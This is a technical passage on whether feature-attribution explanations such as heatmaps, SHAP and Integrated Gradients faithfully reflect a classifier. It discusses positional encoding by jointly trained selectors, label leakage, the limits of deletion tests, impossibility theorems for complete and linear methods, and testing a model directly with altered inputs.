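Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that the positions of selected words can encode the answer also applies to pixels. Suppose a program decides whether a patient has pneumonia, then selects the top-left pixel of the X-ray if so and the top-right pixel if not. Both pixels are always black. A second network that receives only the selected pixel and its position can learn which answer each position stands for and match the program's answer every time. One pixel is then enough to predict the output, so the explanation is perfect by the usual standard,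 even though the pixel's content explains nothing.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that in methods that train a selector and a predictor together, the selector can classify the input itself and signal the class to the predictor through the position of the features it selects. One such method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each handwritten digit, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. They also prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, methods that also penalise the number of selected features do best by selecting at most one.

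Encoding can also hide a feature that the prediction depends on. For patients with chest pain, for example, a blood test for heart damage might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can use the blood test result to choose the more informative image, then leave the blood test out because the choice of image already reveals the result. In three simulated datasets of this type, three jointly trained methods selected the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

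ROAR doesn't catch this, since the retrained network can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which instead trains one network on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. The random masks are unrelated to the label, so the network has no code to learn. EVAL-X classified 11.4% of digits correctly from the one pixel L2X selected in each image, about the same as guessing. The result may have been lower because a single pixel is unlike the half-visible digits EVAL-X was trained on, but nobody could expect to identify a digit from one pixel anyway. EVAL-X classified 86.7% of digits correctly from the pixels selected by REAL-X, a method that trains its predictor in the same way.

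Heatmaps such as Grad-CAM aren't trained to send codes, so this danger mainly applies to learned explainers and tests that retrain. EVAL-X also shares a limit with ROAR. If its network learns from the true labels, a good result shows that the selected pixels contain evidence about the label, but not that the classifier used it. Training the network to reproduce the classifier's outputs instead would bring the test closer to measuring faithfulness.

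### Evidence that a map leaves out

A map can also score too well by highlighting only the evidence for one class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage. In their example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission given the whole note is 55%. A map of the evidence for readmission gives "denies" a low value. If a reader or an insertion test keeps only the top-ranked words, "chest pain" remains without "denies", and the chance of readmission appears to be 80%.

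An insertion test rewards this because the score rises above its value for the full note. The sufficiency measure of DeYoung and colleagues, where lower is better, also rewards it, giving 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25. The full note would get 0.

Jethani and colleagues prove that a map that depends on the true label can leak it, so that the map's top features predict the label better on average than the full input does. This can't happen with maps made without the label. Making the map for the predicted class removes the leak on average, but the map can still make the prediction look more certain than it is for particular patients. On heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes, the top features chosen by several common methods predicted the true label better than the full input did. Errors in the scoring network could explain some of the excess, but it was larger than for methods that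 can't leak the label on average.

Those methods value a set of features by how well it preserves the probabilities of all the classes:

*v*(*S*) = − Σ *p*(*c* | full input) · log[ *p*(*c* | full input) / *p*(*c* | *S*) ], summed over the classes *c*

For the hospital note without "denies", this is −[0.55 · log(0.55/0.80) + 0.45 · log(0.45/0.20)], or about −0.16. The full note gets 0, the highest possible value, so a selection that exaggerates the risk now scores lower. In practice, when the other methods explained the predicted class, methods of this kind gave the best results on the heart recordings and retinal photographs, but LIME and a variant of SHAP did best on the hospital notes.

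The map of the hospital note may be entirely faithful if it shows "denies" in a second colour, as evidence against readmission. The error comes from keeping only the top of the ranking, as insertion tests do, and as readers do when they look only at the bright areas.

### What a good result supports

A good deletion result supports the claim that, for this classifier, class and fill, removing patches in the map's order lowers the score faster than removing them in some other order. The strength of the claim depends on that other order. Beating a random order shows little, because a map that marks edges or the centre of the image might do it without any access to the classifier. Hooker and colleagues included an edge detector for this reason. Given Song and colleagues' result, a smoothed edge map would be a fairer comparison for a smooth heatmap.

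Grad-CAM's results on the breast scans are good evidence of this limited kind. Grad-CAM beat the random order under three of the four removal rules, including one that paints nothing over the scan. A doctor could conclude that, on average, the patches it ranked highly affected this network's confidence more than other patches did. But an average over 116 scans doesn't show that any one patient's map is faithful. To check a single map, a tester could compare its order with a thousand random orders on the same scan, using a removal rule that the heatmap method did not use.

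Even then, the result wouldn't confirm the sizes of the numbers in the map, because the test uses only their order. It also wouldn't rule out that the network uses the lowest-ranked patches, because the score may already be as low as it can get by the time the test reaches them.

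## Can a heatmap tell how the classifier would respond to a change?

Deletion tests remove whole patches, but people also use attributions to predict the effects of other changes. A developer might ask whether a slightly fainter hospital token would lower the pneumonia score, and a rejected borrower might ask whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the attribution alone can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

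### One feature, four models

Suppose a model has a single feature *t*, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then leaves a method no choice, because the only attribution has to equal *f*(1) − *f*(0). Here are four models with very different shapes:

- Model A is *f*(*t*) = *t*.
- Model B climbs to 2 at *t* = 0.5, then falls in a straight line through 1 at *t* = 1.
- Model C falls from 1 to 0.5 at *t* = 0.5, then equals *t*.
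- Model D climbs to 1 at *t* = 0.5 and stays flat.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Slope at 1 | Score at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A, B and D have the same attribution, but a small increase in *t* raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves D's unchanged. A and C respond identically near the input, yet their attributions differ, and a reader relying on C's attribution of zero would wrongly conclude that its score doesn't depend on *t*.

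All of these attributions are calculated correctly. An attribution of 1 means the score is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, which is true of A, B and D. The plain gradient correctly gives the effect of small changes in all four models, but it doesn't show the rise in D's score from the baseline.

### The question as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model near one input. For example, one could be that the score rises as a feature increases within a small range around its present value, and the other that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and chooses between the hypotheses by applying a decision rule to it, which may involve randomness.

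The rule's specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that one is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit each hypothesis. The theorem is that, for any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A perfect rule would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Always answering "rises", whatever the attribution, gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and flipping a coin gives 1/2 for each. In both cases the two values add up to 1, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

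The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*_d(*x*_d), a linear method gives each feature the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP meet both conditions. Observational SHAP is not linear, since it can give *x*₂ a nonzero attribution when the model is just *x*₁. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it but leave the proof to future work.

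They also make two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range in question. A black baseline satisfies this for a bright pixel, but not for a pixel that is already black. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this, because many compute functions made of such pieces.

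### Why the proof works

The proof builds two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same attribution. Start with a one-feature function that rises within the chosen range, and extend it beyond the range with a straight line whose slope we can adjust. Linearity lets us consider this feature alone, and completeness then gives

attribution = score at the input − average score over the baseline

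Tilting the line changes the baseline average but not the behaviour near the input, so we can give the feature any attribution we like. Choose the tilt that makes it zero. Then do the same with a function that falls within the range. (In the four-model table, changing the score at 0 has the same effect as tilting the line.)

Any decision rule now receives a zero from both models. If the rule outputs "rises" with probability *q*, its specificity is at most *q* and its sensitivity is at most 1 − *q*, so their sum is at most 1. The same construction works for any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to a watermark and ignoring it. Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features.

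This theorem concerns what a user can infer from an attribution method's result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements. Other theorems do have that form. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can always respect which changes would help the user and also stay stable under small changes to the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

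### Tests on trained networks

The theorem allows for models that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 test examples per network. To find out how the network actually responded to a change, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies.

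In the first task, recourse, the user must say whether increasing or decreasing a feature would give the higher average score. The decision rule is to answer "increase" if the attribution is above a threshold. In the second, the spurious-feature task, the user must say whether the score is unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varies more than in 80% of comparison cases. The rule for this task uses the size of the attribution and ignores its sign. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds for each rule.

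SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, though not reliably. On images, all the methods were close to random.

Part of the recourse result comes from the decision rule. Suppose a linear model returns 2*t*, the baseline is 0 and the input is −1. The attribution is −2, so the rule tends to give "decrease", although increasing *t* would raise the score. This error occurs whenever a feature is below its baseline, so with an average baseline the rule can be wrong about half the time even for a linear model. A user who knew the model was linear could divide −2 by the input's difference from the baseline, −1, and get the correct slope of 2.

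This probably helps explain why Integrated Gradients did better overall with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since hardly any value lies below the minimum. The recourse experiment is therefore good evidence against reading a positive attribution as "more of this would raise the score", but weaker evidence that the attributions contain nothing useful about the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published applications use attributions this way.

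The image results are harder to interpret. The experiment treated each pixel as a feature and checked only a sample of ten, whereas people who look at heatmaps usually care about regions. Its version of LIME also fitted a linear model to 100 noisy copies of each image, instead of copies with super-pixels hidden. That is far too few copies to estimate a coefficient for each pixel, since even the smallest images had 784 pixels.

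The gradient's failure on images is more surprising, because it should predict the effect of a slight change to one pixel well. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks for tabular data are simpler, which would make their gradients more useful. Rounding may also have contributed. The results were similar for changes between 1% and 50% of a feature's range, but with smaller changes the networks' outputs sometimes didn't change at all.

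### How much does the worst case matter?

A decision rule that was right for 99% of models could still fail by the theorem's standard, because the theorem measures specificity and sensitivity in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study a very small class of models, *f*(*t*) = *a·t*ⁿ − *t*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that, for suitable baselines that average zero, the attribution at *t* = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these models.

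Take *n* = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. At *t* = 1,

attribution = 0.36*a* − 1

slope = 2*a* − 1

The signs differ when *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. Reading the sign would therefore give the right answer 69% of the time, but so would always answering "falls" without looking at the attribution. A user who knew that the model had this form could do much better. For example, an attribution of −0.64 implies that *a* = 1, so the slope is 1, even though the attribution is negative.

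So what an attribution reveals depends on what the user already knows about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this idea into a general theory for tabular data. They start with all the models the user considers possible that give the observed score for the input. An explanation is informative if it can rule out at least one pattern of predictions those models could produce on some finite sample of other inputs.

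By this definition, interventional SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can give almost any other inputs arbitrary scores, using tiny branches that leave the SHAP values unchanged. Explaining any finite number of inputs doesn't change this. If the tree's depth has a known limit, the same SHAP values become informative.

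This standard is demanding because an explanation must rule something out with certainty. A user may reasonably think some models more likely than others after seeing an explanation that rules none out, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic learning to future work. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes a single pattern of predictions, even though excluding it may be of no practical use.

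Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can detect whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are. But how small the changes must be depends on the model. No single range works for every smooth model, because a score can be flat at the input and start to climb just beyond it. This is why Günther and colleagues find the gradient uninformative for differentiable functions in general. It becomes informative if there are known limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change.

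Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, relate such limits to the size of the error. For a smooth model and a method that satisfies completeness, linearity and two further conditions, they show that

attribution = gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

The size of the remainder is at most ½·*L*·*d*·*M*, where *d* is the number of features, *M* is the model's greatest curvature, and *L* measures how much the method's output can change when the model changes slightly. If the model is linear, the remainder is zero and a user can recover the slope. But a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so the bound allows a large remainder even when the network's curvature is small.

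An explanation can also guarantee how the classifier responds to some changes. Günther and colleagues show that a rule such as "every applicant with an income above this level and debt below that one gets the same decision" is informative for decision trees of any depth, provided it has no exceptions. The closest input with a different label is also informative, because every input nearer than that must have the original label. In practice, the programs that search for such inputs aren't guaranteed to find the closest one.

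### Choosing a method to fit the change

Han and colleagues, who treat explanations as simple models fitted in different neighbourhoods, suggest a more practical response: pick the method that suits the alterations of interest. They tested this on networks that predict life expectancy from data about countries, by altering the features that each method ranked lowest. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients were best at identifying features that made little difference when replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best when random noise was added instead.

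They also use sine waves to show what hiding a feature can miss. If *f*(*t*) = sin(π*t*), the score is 0 both when the feature is fully absent (*t* = 0) and when it is fully present (*t* = 1). Occlusion, LIME and SHAP use the score only at these two points, so they all return zero, although the slope at *t* = 1 is about −3.1.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem goes further than the "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues. Their theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail in the neighbourhood of the input being explained. In Han and colleagues' theorem, the neighbourhood that an explanation fits badly might be far from anything the user cares about.

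One response is to design methods that depend less on distant inputs, as *VARSHAP* (2025) does with a local attribution based on variance. Another is to give up completeness and linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, meets neither condition because it uses only the differences between its scores. Adding 5 to every score would change their sum without changing anything the method computes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't show that the method predicts the effects of changes well. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME either, and LIME was still close to random on many of the tasks.

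### Querying the classifier directly

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to state the question precisely and then run the classifier on altered inputs. Suppose we want to know whether a score of zero changes by at least ε when one feature increases by up to δ. If the score can't change by more than *L* per unit of the feature, we can try *n* random values in the range and answer "yes" if any of them raises the score. This never gives a false alarm when the score stays at zero, and the paper gives its sensitivity as

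1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each try has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five tries find it 92% of the time. For a question about *p* features that can all change together, the chance per try falls to 0.4^*p*. A sensitivity of 90% would then take about 22,000 runs of the classifier for ten pixels of a watermark, and about 10¹⁰² runs for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels.

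These figures are optimistic because they assume that the effect peaks well inside the range. If it appears only when all ten pixels are near the top of their ranges, each try has a 0.2¹⁰ chance of finding it, and the same sensitivity takes about 22 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing queries avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. The calculation requires a value for *L*, which users of a trained network rarely know.

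Narrower questions take much less computation to answer. A developer can find out whether replacing one hospital's token with another's changes the score for a particular X-ray by editing the image and running the classifier once more. Checking twenty tokens takes twenty runs and requires no assumption about how smooth the network is. The results cover only the edits the developer tried, but they are direct observations of the classifier's behaviour.

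*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies this approach to people whom a lender has turned down. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of its feasible changes that would lead to approval. The person's other features stay fixed unless they must change too. In one example, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

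In a real credit dataset, they found an applicant who couldn't have gained approval through any of the four features with the largest SHAP values. Some of these features couldn't be changed, and changing the others alone wouldn't have been enough. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have reversed the decision, and SHAP ranked neither in the top four. The SHAP values may still have accurately described how the applicant's score differed from the average.

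Responsiveness scores consider one feature at a time, so they are all zero when an applicant would have to change two features at once to get a different decision. They also depend on a list of feasible changes, which is fairly easy to write for a loan application but much harder for an X-ray. A lesion could be smaller, fainter or in another part of the lung, and the developer would need a realistic image of each version before trusting the classifier's response.
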